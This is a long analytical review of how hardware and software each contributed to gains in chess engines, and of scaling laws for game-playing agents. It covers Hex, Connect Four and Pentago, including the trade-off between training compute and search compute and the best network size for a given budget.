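Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had answered the same general argument five years before Felten's version. Yudkowsky accepted that exponentially more compute gives a fixed chess program only linear gains in search depth and Elo, but he thought adding compute was only one of several ways to improve a program.

His first counterexample was software. He compared Deep Blue, which had a rating of about 2700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, with Deep Rybka 3, which SSDF rated at 3202 on a home computer that he credited with 2.4 billion. Rybka was about 500 points stronger with a fifth of the computing power. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the fivefold reduction should have lowered its rating by about 170 points, so on these figures better software added about 670.

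But the figures are unreliable. The computer's processor ran at 2.4 GHz and had four cores, so Yudkowsky seems to have used its clock speed as a count of operations. A count of floating-point operations also probably leaves out Deep Blue's custom chess chips, which did nearly all of its searching. Better software clearly helped, but we can't tell from this comparison how much. The comparison also doesn't refute Felten, who had included exponential improvement in algorithms among the inputs that together produced linear progress.

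Yudkowsky's second point was that returns on investment in intelligence don't follow a single law. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and he argued that the gain in ability was far larger than logarithmic returns would suggest. He attributed most of the gain to better "algorithms" in the brain, and saw no sign in the fossil record that each further improvement had taken evolution ten times as long as the last. If he is right, a forecast depends on which example it is based on, whether that is chess or human evolution. He acknowledged that he didn't have enough data for quantitative predictions and that his model gave only vague, qualitative ones.

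His third point is that better chess programs did not make their creators better programmers. The people who improved the programs had the same kind of brain in 2006 as in 1957, and no chess program designed its successor. Yudkowsky therefore proposed to model a program's strength as a function of computing power and the accumulated work of human engineers, and then to ask what changes if the engineers themselves improve. In Felten's equation, by contrast, the machine's intelligence sets the rate of its own improvement. Chess ratings can suggest what the returns on compute might look like in such an equation, but they can't test this feedback because chess programs never had it.

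## How much of the chess gain came from hardware and how much from software

Researchers have tried two ways of separating the effects of faster computers from those of better programs. Some estimate how many rating points faster hardware should have added and credit software with the rest. Others run old and new programs on the same machine. Estimates of hardware's share of the gain range from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths, partly because the methods measure different things.

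### Subtracting the hardware gain

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, applied the first method to chess, Go and four other areas. Chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades. She described estimates of hardware's contribution as very noisy but consistent with about half of the gain.

One of her estimates comes from 2008, when SSDF moved to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program gained 120 points. CCRL's ratings suggest that each of the two doublings in cores was worth 30 to 60 points and the 64-bit system about 30. That leaves at most 30 points for the doubled processor speed, though chess forums usually put such a doubling at 60. If hardware speed doubles every two years and a doubling adds 30 to 60 points, hardware provides 15 to 30 of the 50 points a year.

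The evidence that software improved is more direct. On equal hardware, CCRL rated Rybka 4.1 about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. But nearly all the progress after 2006 came in a single jump, so Grace was reluctant to generalize from it.

An older estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn was that between 1978 and 1989, the best programs gained 200 points for every extra ply that faster hardware allowed. Belle had gained about as much per ply with no change to its software. Together, the two figures would mean that software improvements added nothing to playing strength in eleven years, which Grace considered implausible.

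In 2010, Robert Hyatt compared the current version of his chess program, Crafty, with the 1995 version on the same machine. The newer version was 360 points stronger, as reported in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014). Hyatt also estimated that computers had become about 1,000 times faster, or ten doublings, and that Crafty gained about 80 points per doubling. By these estimates, hardware added about 800 points, roughly two thirds of the combined gain of 1,160.

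Hyatt doubted that Crafty had really improved by more than 1,100 points, but he expected the ratio of hardware to software gains to hold. That expectation is questionable because he measured the software gain directly but calculated the hardware gain by assuming a constant 80 points per doubling. If the average over ten doublings were 50 points, hardware's share would fall to 58 percent.

### Stockfish 8 on the computers of the 1990s

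Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how strong a modern program would have been on older computers. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the software to do it does not yet exist. Hippke worried that a new AI system might then run on many existing machines at once.

He had Stockfish 8 play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and several older engines. He then used old benchmarks to convert its search speed into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), a measure of processor speed, and looked up when processors of that speed came out. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level of 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. With modern software, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him.

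Hippke put the largest overhang at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The overhang was smaller on the even slower machines of the 386 era, where he thinks no algorithm can do much. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, lost more strength than Stockfish when he slowed it down. It reached about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed only half the compute to reach that level.

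A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke replaced the MIPS figures with speeds people had measured by running Stockfish 8 on old processors. MIPS ratings leave out factors that affect a real search, such as memory speed. With the new speeds, Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware, while the PC programs of the time reached it in about 2006. Hippke put this gap at about ten years and recalled his earlier estimate as about 15, although the figure in the 2020 article was slightly more than ten.

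Hippke seems to have reached the revised date by treating nodes per move as nodes per second. In his tests, a rating of 2850 takes about 83,000 nodes per move. He plotted hardware speed as rising from 200,000 nodes per second in 2000 to 100 million in 2022, and that trend passes through 83,000 nodes per second in 1997. A computer that fast would need only one second per move. Tournament pace allows three minutes, so 460 nodes per second would be enough, and he lists a 386 from 1989 at 1,000 nodes per second. On these figures, the overhang would be at least 17 years.

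That number isn't reliable either. Hippke had to recompile Stockfish for the oldest processors, which also had much less memory than he gave it in the tests. He thought the speeds he matched to years before 2000 could be off by a factor of a few. On the other hand, software written specifically for a 386 would run faster on one than Stockfish 8 does.

### Christiano's question

Slowing down a new program shows only how well modern software runs on small computers. In July 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano also asked how well old software runs on modern computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he divided progress in chess into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how much software might improve if far more research went into it. Adaptation complicates this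 question because a program tuned for a large computer may look like a great advance on that computer but a small one on others.

He proposed two matches between the leading engines of two very different periods:

1. Run the old engine on the hardware of its time, and find out how little compute the new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on modern hardware, and find out how much compute the old engine needs to beat it.

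In the first match, the new engine plays under the conditions the old one was designed for. Any reduction in the hardware it needs to win reflects general improvement, and probably understates it, since few people still write chess software for tiny machines. The second match measures general improvement and adaptation together. If the new engine won the first match with 1 percent of the old hardware, but the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware to win the second, most of the gap between 100 and 10,000 would come from adaptation.

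Christiano asked that both engines have the same memory when they run on old hardware, and that a third engine serve as a check on the results. He also wanted to exclude opening books and endgame tables if producing them had taken more compute than was feasible in the earlier period. He offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of the experiment.

In the discussion, Hippke guessed that about 70 percent of the gain came from software and 30 percent from hardware. He counted 700 points from eight years of improvements to Stockfish at constant compute, and 375 points from hardware that had become 400 times faster. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which at his figure of 70 points per doubling would add about 605 points. Software's share would then be 54 percent.

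### Old engines on new hardware

Hippke first tried running an old engine on a modern computer. Rebel 6, a version of one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish. The gap in strength is therefore very large, but its size can't be estimated from games that one side always loses.

He had more success comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Between those years, the speed of a good desktop processor rose from 10 to 78 million nodes per second, roughly a factor of eight. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times the compute, but it needed about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13.

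Hardware accounts for 33 percent of the total gain over the eight years using the CCRL ratings, and 23 percent using self-tests. The total is the 189 points from hardware plus the software gain, which is the rating gap between the versions on equal hardware (379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in self-tests). Hippke concluded that hardware explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress, but he divided the 189 points by the software gain alone instead of the total.

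Measuring the gains as compute factors avoids having to choose a rating scale. Software contributed a factor of 32, or five doublings, and hardware a factor of eight, or three doublings, so hardware supplied 38 percent of the doublings. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, though he expected longer games to give a similar result.

For the longer period, Hippke plotted playing strength against computing power for Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 because it has no neural network, so the comparison leaves out training compute. He concluded that modern software could have won the 1995 title with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, and that modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. These gains amount to about 5.6 doublings from software and more than ten from hardware.

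Christiano also noted that software looks far more important if the target is the level of play in 2015, because old programs basically can't reach that level however much compute they get.

### Why the answer depends on the level of play

Part of the explanation is that some improvements save more work the deeper a program searches. In *Hardware vs Software*, a forum thread about Hyatt's view that hardware deserved the credit, a participant called CRoberson gave alpha-beta search as a counterexample. Its savings, like those of later shortcuts, multiply with every ply. If better shortcuts reduce the number from 4 to 2, the program needs 2^d times fewer nodes to search d plies:

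| Search depth | Saving |
|---|---|
| 5 plies | 32× |
| 10 plies | about 1,000× |
| 20 plies | about 1 million× |

A slow computer that never gets beyond a few plies gains little from shortcuts like these.

Stockfish's neural network shows the same pattern, since in Meloni's tests it helped only at higher node counts.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the split between hardware and software. Suppose an old and a new engine are both rated 2000 when they get a thousandth of the compute of a 1995 computer. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 150 points to the old engine's rating and 300 to the new one's. With less than a thousandth of the 1995 compute, the new engine is weaker. In this example, a modern computer is 1,000 times as fast as the one from 1995.

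| | 1995 computer | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2450 | 2900 |
| New engine | 2900 | 3800 |

The total gain is 1,350 points. If we first move the old engine to the modern computer, hardware adds 450 points and the new software then adds 900, so hardware gets a third of the credit. If we first install the new engine on the 1995 computer, software adds 450 points and the faster computer then adds 900, so hardware gets two thirds. Neither order is more correct. They give different answers because the new engine makes better use of extra compute, so 450 of the points require both the new engine and the faster computer.

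Christiano's two matches would also give very different results. To equal the old engine's 2450, the new engine needs 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute than at the crossing point, or about 1/32 of the 1995 computer. To equal the new engine's 3800, the old engine needs 12 orders of magnitude more than at the crossing point, which is a million times the compute of the modern machine. With straight lines, the software saving at rating R is

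orders of magnitude saved = (R − 2000) × (1/150 − 1/300)

so it grows steadily with the level of play. Real engines also gain less from each doubling as they get stronger. If the old engine's curve flattened out at 3000, no amount of compute would get it to 3800.

A reader of Christiano's results suggested a simple formula with a similar effect. If a rating grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, plus a steady software gain, and compute grows exponentially, then

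R = log(t) + t

where t is time in suitable units. The yearly gain is 1/t from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware contributes more before t = 1 and software contributes more afterwards, with no change in how fast computers or programs improve. The formula is only a guess from the shape of the curves, but it illustrates why a share measured for 1975 to 1995 may not apply to 2005 to 2025.

### Does computing power explain 88 percent?

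In the chess regression by Thompson and colleagues, computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in ratings. That share includes any software gains that rose alongside computing power, because the regression has no measure of software. The remaining 12 percent may therefore understate the contribution of factors such as better algorithms.

Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power adds 121 points and better software adds 17 points a year. In the researchers' data, computing power grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold increase takes about seven years, in which software adds another 121 points. A regression on computing power alone would then give 242 points per tenfold increase, the slope they report, even though hardware produced only half the gain. The regression could still explain 88 percent of the variation.

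Adding the year as a second variable would not help much. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for correlated inputs. If two inputs have a correlation of ρ, n observations separate their effects only about as well as n(1 − ρ²) observations would if the inputs were uncorrelated. In a well-known dataset on US productivity and research, this reduces 67 yearly observations to the equivalent of about three.

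The chess data make it hard to separate the effect of hardware from the effect of time, because the year alone explains 88 percent of the variation in the programs' computing power. If that holds for the 31 programs in the regression, they provide as much information about the separate effects as fewer than four independent observations (31 × 0.12 ≈ 3.7).

Another difficulty is that the researchers measured computing power in positions searched per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine. A program that spends longer evaluating each position searches fewer per second on the same computer. Better evaluation can therefore make a program stronger while lowering its measured computing power.

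Thompson and colleagues say their evidence for cause and effect comes from experiments in each field, not from the regression. They add that the owners of these systems would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power if it didn't help. They concede that this argument may be weaker for chess after 1997, when spending on hardware fell. Experiments such as Ken Thompson's with Belle support the claim that computing power improves play, but not theQuantitative claim that its share is 88 percent. In the regression study's own check on changes in rating, computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation in chess.

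In their conclusion, they also describe computing power's contribution as implicitly including the algorithm changes needed to use it. The 88 percent is therefore best read as the combined share of bigger computers, software adapted to them, and any other software gains that happened to rise along with computing power.

### Software progress at constant compute

More recent work avoids this problem by measuring software separately. Stockfish suits this approach because the project tests its versions against each other on equal hardware. Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's rating gains into the increase in speed that would have produced the same gains. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on Fishtest, the project's public testing system.

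*GATE* (2025), an economic model that forecasts the effects of AI automation, bases its estimate of returns to software research partly on this analysis and describes the Stockfish data as by far the best available. It assumes that the pace of progress rises as human effort to the power of about 0.4, so doubling the effort makes progress about 32 percent faster. To convert from effort to money, the model multiplies the exponent by 0.35, which gives 0.14, so doubling the budget makes progress about 10 percent faster. An exponent from one open-source chess project may not apply to AI research in general, and the model allows a wide range around it.

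*PAWN* (2026), a study of how neural networks value chess pieces, gives ratings of 2747 for the first version of Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. That is a gain of 945 points in about 17 years, or 55 a year, slightly more than Grace's figure for hardware and software together. However, the two ratings come from different sources and may not assume the same hardware.

A single release can account for a noticeable part of such a gain. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) reports that Stockfish 12, the first version with a neural network, was roughly 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11. All of that gain counts as software in a match on equal hardware. But one of Christiano's readers argued that training networks as large as those in the strongest engines would have been implausible on ordinary processors of 20 years earlier. If so, part of the gain counted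 as software depends on the compute used to train the network.

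## Hex, 2021: a law for training compute and an exchange rate for search

The history of chess engines provides little evidence of how much training compute increases playing strength, because programmers wrote most of the strong engines by hand. Jones measured this effect by training agents of many sizes from scratch on one game, Hex, with one method. Jones also varied the board size and estimated how much search during play a given amount of training can replace.

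### Training on seven board sizes

Hex suits such an experiment because a full board always contains a winning connection for exactly one player, so there are none of the draws that compress the ratings of strong chess engines. The rules are also the same on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the problem harder by changing only the board size. This is true of Go too, but nobody has solved 9×9 Go, whereas MoHex plays perfect Hex on boards up to 9×9.

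Jones used the seven boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Perfect play is rated zero on each, so an agent rated −500 is 500 points below perfect play on that board.

The roughly 200 networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Training compute varied with the network's depth and width and the length of the run. Jones saved up to 21 snapshots per run, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, with each side moving first in half of them, because the first player can always force a win in Hex. The agents searched 64 nodes per move in training and in these games.

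The training took about 500 GPU-hours in total, roughly 4 percent of what KataGo's original run used in Go. An agent could reach perfect play on the 9×9 board in a little under three hours on one GPU.

### Plateau, incline and ceiling

The compute frontier has the same three parts on every board. With very little training, even the best agent plays no better than random, and the rating stays flat. Past a certain amount of compute, the rating climbs in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. It then levels off at zero, the rating of perfect play.

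Jones described this shape with a change-point model, which joins straight lines at the points where the trend changes:

plateau = p × N + c1

incline = q × N + s × log10(C) + c2

R = incline, but never below the plateau or above 0

Here N is the length of the board's side, C is training compute, and the other five letters are fitted constants. The slope s is 510 points per tenfold increase in compute, p is about −270, and q is about −430. A larger board shifts the line without changing its slope.

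The compute needed for perfect play follows from setting the incline to zero:

log10(C) = (430 × N − c2) / 510

Each step up in board size adds 430/510, or 0.84, to the logarithm of the compute, which multiplies the compute by about 7. The six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 multiply it by about 118,000.

Setting the incline equal to the plateau gives the compute at which agents first play better than random:

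log10(C) = (160 × N + c1 − c2) / 510

This time each step adds only 0.31, a factor of about 2. Jones's text gives a factor of 4, and its value for the distance between random and perfect play also differs from the one implied by the fitted constants.

| Quantity | Stated in the text | Calculated from the fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Elo per tenfold increase in training compute | 500 | 510 |
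| Extra compute for perfect play, per board size | 7× | 7× |
| Extra compute to leave random play, per board size | 4× | 2× |
| Extra distance from random to perfect play, per board size | 500 points | 270 points |

The stated figures can't all be right. If perfect play takes 7 times as much compute on the next larger board and leaving random play takes 4 times as much, the incline lengthens by a factor of 7/4, or 0.24 orders of magnitude. At 500 points per order of magnitude, that adds about 120 points to the distance from random to perfect play, far less than the stated 500. The fitted constants agree with one another because they come from one set of equations. The slope and the sevenfold increase are the safer results, since they appear in both columns.

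Even these figures depend on how the agents are rated. Jones also fitted the model to ratings from a different evaluation method, which gave a slope of about 600 points and a tenfold increase in compute for each step up in board size.

A slope of 500 is about twice what Thompson and colleagues found for the history of chess and Go programs. But their slopes are based only on the hardware that programs used during play, while Jones's is based only on training compute, so the comparison doesn't show that Hex agents make better use of compute.

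### Predicting larger boards from smaller ones

Because all the inclines are parallel, results on one board size predict results on the next. If the best 7×7 agent at some level of training compute is rated −200, the best 8×8 agent with the same compute should be rated about −630, as long as that is still above random play. With 7 times the compute, the best 8×8 agent should also be rated −200.

Jones tested such predictions by fitting the model to only the smaller boards and comparing its forecasts with the measured frontiers of the larger ones. The errors shrank roughly exponentially as the fit included more board sizes.

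This saves a lot of compute. If each board size needs 7 times as much compute as the one below it, training to perfect play once on every board from 3×3 to 7×7 takes less than 3 percent of the compute needed on 9×9. Researchers could already use scaling laws for language models to predict a large network's performance from small networks, and the Hex experiment added a way to predict performance on a large problem from small problems. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out, a developer can then work out the compute budget for a target strength before training starts.

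The forecasts get less certain as the board gets larger. Perfect play on 11×11, a common size for competitive games, should take 49 times as much compute as on 9×9 if compute grows by a factor of 7 with each step in board size, and 100 times as much if the factor is 10. Starting from three GPU-hours for 9×9, that is about 6 days or 12 days on one GPU. For 19×19, the two factors give estimates that differ by a factor of 35, and there is no perfect player to check them against.

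Jones also wanted to know whether strength would jump at some point. A jump at a certain level of compute could mean that agents had discovered an important idea, and a jump at a certain board size could mean that some ideas only become available in more complex games. Neither appeared, but the frontier is a poor place to look for sudden discoveries because it takes the best result from many networks, so a jump in one of them may not show.

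### Does twice the compute win two games in three?

On the incline, Jones's rule that twice the compute wins two games in three slightly understates the advantage. Playing strength rises by 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, or 150 per doubling, and a 150-point lead gives an expected score of 0.70. A score of 2/3 requires a lead of only 120 points, which takes 1.74 times the compute.

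For a single doubling the difference is small, but it grows with the gap in compute.

| Compute advantage | 400 points per tenfold | 500 points per tenfold | 600 points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.667 | 0.704 | 0.739 |
| 5× | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.918 |
| 10× | 0.909 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| 100× | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

With a hundred times the compute, the stronger agent loses about one game in 100 if the slope is 400 and one in 300 if it is 500. With twice the compute, it scores about 0.67 or 0.70, respectively. A match of 1,024 games has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points at the latter scores, so even one such match could just about distinguish the two slopes. The rule is good enough as a memory aid, but the slope's difference from 400 matters more when it is used as evidence for a theory of why agents improve.

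### The random-number model

The theory in question is a toy model. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the player with the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, all n + m numbers are equally likely to be the highest. The first player therefore wins with probability

P = n / (n + m)

If two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins with probability 2/3. The win probability follows the Bradley-Terry model with the number of draws as the strength parameter gamma, so ten times as many draws are worth exactly 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves this as a theorem and uses it as a yardstick for language-model agents. The theorem holds for any continuous distribution of random numbers, since only their order matters.

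Jones suggested that Hex might work in a similar way. Each agent would have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, and the agent that found the better strategy would win. Jones conceded that the match between model and data might be a coincidence.

The model explains why a rating could rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and why the slope could be the same on every board size. A larger board changes which strategies are good, but the best of 200 randomly drawn strategies still has a 2/3 chance of beating the best of 100.

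The toy model predicts the wrong slope. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) mentions a way to picture playing strength as a lottery, which it credits to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds gamma tickets, and a single draw decides the game. In the toy model, twice the compute gives a player twice as many tickets. But at 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, gamma grows as compute to the power of 1.25, so twice the compute gives 2.4 times as many tickets and ten times the compute gives 18 times as many. This would make sense if later training produced better strategies than earlier training, as learning from one's own games is meant to do. Jones's data don't show whether that is the reason.

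The toy model also lacks the plateau at random play and the ceiling at perfect play. In the model, two draws beat one draw two times in three, while real agents gain nothing from extra compute until they have enough to do better than random play. More draws can always produce a higher number, but a perfect Hex player can't improve. Because the model has no perfect player, it can't predict how much compute perfect play requires or explain why that amount grows sevenfold with each step up in board size.

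The gain of 400 points per tenfold increase depends on the draws being independent. Liu and colleagues analyze a variant in which each player first commits to a random approach and then makes all its draws within that approach. The draws follow a bell curve whose centre depends on the approach. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 draws raises the expected best result by only about 0.6 standard deviations, and each further tenfold increase adds less. Eventually the choice of approach decides almost every game, so a player with ten times the draws wins only about half the time and the gain falls towards zero. A training run that settles early on one style of play might behave like this. Jones's frontier avoids part of the problem because it can switch to a different network whenever one stops improving.

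### Ten times the training for fifteen times the search

All the results so far come from agents that searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search of the 9×9 snapshots from 1 to 512 nodes, without further training. Larger searches made the agents considerably stronger. The rating followed an S-shaped curve, rising most steeply in the middle and then levelling off.

An agent can therefore reach a given rating with a lot of training and little search, or with less training and more search. Jones plotted these combinations for a series of ratings, with both amounts of compute on logarithmic scales. The combinations for each rating lie close to a straight line, and the lines for different ratings are roughly parallel. Their slope means that ten times the train-time compute can replace about 15 times the test-time compute:

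log10(S) = constant − 1.18 × log10(C)

S is the search compute per move, C is training compute, and the constant depends on the rating. The 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. Doubling training compute reduces the search compute needed for a given rating by a factor of about 2.3.

It may seem odd that S-shaped curves produce straight lines. The lines don't require each tenfold increase in search to add the same number of points. They only require the rating to depend on one combined quantity,

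R = f(1.18 × log10(C) + log10(S))

where f can have any rising shape, including an S. Wherever an agent is on that curve, ten times the training then has the same effect as 15 times the search. The exchange rate can be constant even where both kinds of compute bring diminishing returns.

Suppose an agent needs 450 nodes per move to reach some rating. With 100 times as much training, it would need only 2 nodes per move, because the search required falls by a factor of 15 × 15, or 225.

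| Training compute | Search needed for the same rating |
|---|---|
| 1× | 450 nodes |
| 10× | 30 nodes |
| 100× | 2 nodes |
| 1,000× | less than 1 node, so no further saving is possible |

Training can replace search only down to a single node, because an agent has to run its network at least once to choose a move. More training then makes the agent stronger but can't reduce search any further. Going from 512 nodes to 1 corresponds to about 200 times as much training, so with a network of fixed size the trade can't extend much beyond two orders of magnitude.

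The table also assumes that every node takes the same amount of compute. If the agent with 100 times the training has a larger network, a single node might take as much compute as four nodes of the smaller network. Its budget under the exchange rate is only two of those smaller nodes, so it can't achieve the full theoretical saving.

### When extra training is worth it

Multiplying the training compute by 10 cuts the search for one move to a fifteenth, but the two factors apply to very different amounts of compute. Training happens once and takes hours, while choosing a move takes a fraction of a second. If the agent played only one game, the extra training would use far more compute than the shorter searches saved.

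Extra training pays off if the agent plays enough. Let M be the number of moves it will ever play. Its total compute is C + M × S without the extra training, and 10 × C + M × S/15 with it. The second total is smaller if

M × S > 9.6 × C

The tenfold increase in training reduces total compute only if the agent would otherwise have used almost ten times its original training compute on play. With the exchange rate of 1.18, total compute for a given rating is lowest when training uses about 1.18 times as much as all later moves together. This calculation ignores the floor and counts operations in training and play equally.

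Jones had expected test-time compute to be much cheaper than train-time compute, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's eventual explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's choices across the whole distribution of positions it might face.

A search covers only positions that can arise from the current one, but its results are lost after the move, while the results of training remain available in every later game. This explains the huge difference in the absolute amounts of training and search compute, but not why the exchange rate is 15 instead of 5 or 50. It is not very surprising that the two kinds of compute can replace each other in an AlphaZero-style agent. Training consists mostly of searches whose results the network learns to predict, so a well-trained network can often predict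 what a new search would have found.

### How far the Hex results reach

Jones measured the training law on seven board sizes but the trade between training and search only on 9×9 Hex, so there is no evidence on whether the exchange rate changes with the difficulty of the problem. All agents trained with 64 search nodes per move, and a different number might have produced networks that benefit more or less from search.

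The networks were small and fully connected, so every neuron received input from every neuron in the previous layer. AlphaZero used convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board. A fully connected network has to learn the same pattern separately for each place it can appear. This disadvantage probably grows with board size, so some of the sevenfold increase per board size may come from the type of network rather than from Hex itself.

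The known ceiling was useful for calibration, but it limits what the experiment can show about games where no program is close to perfect. Fogelson and colleagues cite Jones's results in an argument about whether developers with small budgets can catch up with richer ones. They treat the gain from training compute as open-ended, because playing strength follows a power law, and the gain from search as bounded, because the rating levels off. On Jones's boards, though, the training frontier also rises in a straight line only until the agent reaches perfect play, so the Hex data don't support such a sharp contrast between the two kinds of compute.

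Several later studies have built on the experiment without repeating it. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero, Gupta and colleagues fitted a formula to the ratings of one of Jones's networks at smaller search sizes, and report that it accurately predicted the ratings at larger ones. The formula joins several power laws with smooth bends. Even with a single bend it has six adjustable constants, so an accurate prediction on one short curve shows mainly that the curve is smooth. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) used the strongest published Hex agent and its 21 snapshots to study which concepts the network had learned at each stage, but did not test how strength depends on compute.

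The work of Neumann and Gros is the closest thing to a replication of the training law. They found power laws with nearly identical exponents in Connect Four and Pentago, and they trained each agent six times from different random starting points, which makes it easier to tell a real trend from a lucky run.

A similar relation may hold for tasks without an opponent. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rates agents that learn alone, by comparing their results in simulated two-player games. It sets a random agent's rating to zero and fits the best rating at each level of training compute with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, as on Jones's incline. This extends the form of the training law to other tasks, but like the other follow-up studies, it does not measure again the rate at which training replaces search.

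## Connect Four, Pentago and other games, 2022 to 2025: network size and where the power law fails

Jones's Hex frontier gives the best rating for each amount of training compute, but it doesn't show how large the network should be. In 2022, Neumann and Gros measured the effect of network size separately. They found that playing strength grows as a power of both network size and compute, and that the two laws together predict the best network size for a given amount of compute.

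### Two games with known answers

A Connect Four player has at most 7 moves to choose from, and an average game lasts 25 plies, while a Pentago player can have up to 288 moves to choose from in a game of about 17 plies. Programs can play Connect Four perfectly and Pentago almost perfectly.

The networks all had the same number of layers and differed only in layer width, which ranged from 4 to 256 neurons. In Connect Four, this gave them roughly 600 to 230,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each agent trained for up to 10,000 updates and used 300 simulations per move, both in training and in the rating games. Neumann and Gros repeated every run from six random starting points and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

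Neumann and Gros used a perfect solver as the benchmark for Connect Four. For Pentago, the benchmark was their best agent with ten times as much search, and it took its moves before ply 18 from a 4-terabyte database of perfect play. The ratings of the largest networks levelled off close to these benchmarks, so Neumann and Gros left those networks out of the fits.

Ratings can mislead if all the players have the same habits. As a check, Neumann and Gros rated the Connect Four agents again, using only games against the solver and deliberately weakened versions of it. The exponent for network size was almost the same.

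### The best network size for a budget

| Relation | Connect Four | Pentago | Elo per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength and network size, after full training | 0.88 | 0.87 | about 350 |
| Strength and training compute, at the best size | 0.55 | 0.55 | 220 |
| Best size and training compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | – |

The third exponent follows from the other two. If N is the number of parameters and C the training compute, the Connect Four results are

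γ ∝ N^0.88 (fully trained networks)

γ ∝ C^0.55 (networks of the best size)

Equating the two gives

N_best ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) = C^0.625

With 100 times more compute, the network should therefore be about 18 times larger (100^0.625). The remaining factor of 5.6 goes to training on more positions. The agent's rating should rise by 440 points.

This derivation applies the size law, which describes fully trained networks, to agents on the compute frontier, which are only partly trained. It is exact only if frontier agents of every size fall short of their full strength by the same number of points. Stronger evidence is that the predicted slope matches the sizes of the frontier agents in both games, even though Neumann and Gros adjusted only the height of the line.

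The 440 points also partly reflect extra compute during play. Every agent searched 300 nodes per move, so one with an 18 times larger network used about 18 times as much compute per move. Jones's frontier partly reflects such extra compute too.

### Why training should stop early

A small network improves quickly for the compute it uses, then more and more slowly. A larger one starts behind because it needs more compute to evaluate each position, but it eventually overtakes the small one. The small network is on the frontier only briefly before then, while it is still improving.

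This gives a rule for when to stop training a network. Where a network's training curve touches the frontier, both have the same slope, 220 points per tenfold increase in compute, or about 66 points per doubling. Once doubling the length of training would add less than that, using the compute to train a larger network from the start would produce a stronger agent.

Larger networks also consistently outperformed smaller ones trained on the same number of positions, but they needed more positions in total to reach the frontier.

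### Were AlphaZero's networks too small?

Neumann and Gros extended their trend to the compute that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Both programs' networks were far smaller than the trend predicted. If the law applied to them, networks up to 100 times larger would have reached higher ratings with the same training compute. DeepMind's published training curves are consistent with this, since both show very little improvement over a long final stretch of training.

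The factor of 100 is much less certain. Neumann and Gros note that Go, chess and shogi are far larger games and that DeepMind used convolutional networks. The type of network matters because the trend is based on parameter counts. A fully connected network uses each parameter once per position, while a convolutional network applies most of its parameters at every point of the board, 361 times in Go and 64 times in chess. A convolutional network therefore takes up to 361 times as much compute to run as a fully connected one with the same number of parameters. If we measured network size by compute per position, most or all of the apparent shortfall could disappear.

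The exponent for the best network size is also uncertain. Neumann and Gros trained agents on Oware, a game in which players sow and capture seeds, and found exponents of 0.75 for size and 0.37 for compute, which makes the exponent for the best size 0.49. On that trend, DeepMind's networks were still too small, but by much less. Over seven orders of magnitude of compute, exponents of 0.62 and 0.49 give best sizes that differ by a factor of about 8. Neumann and Gros expect tuning to change their values, as it did for the first scaling laws for language models.

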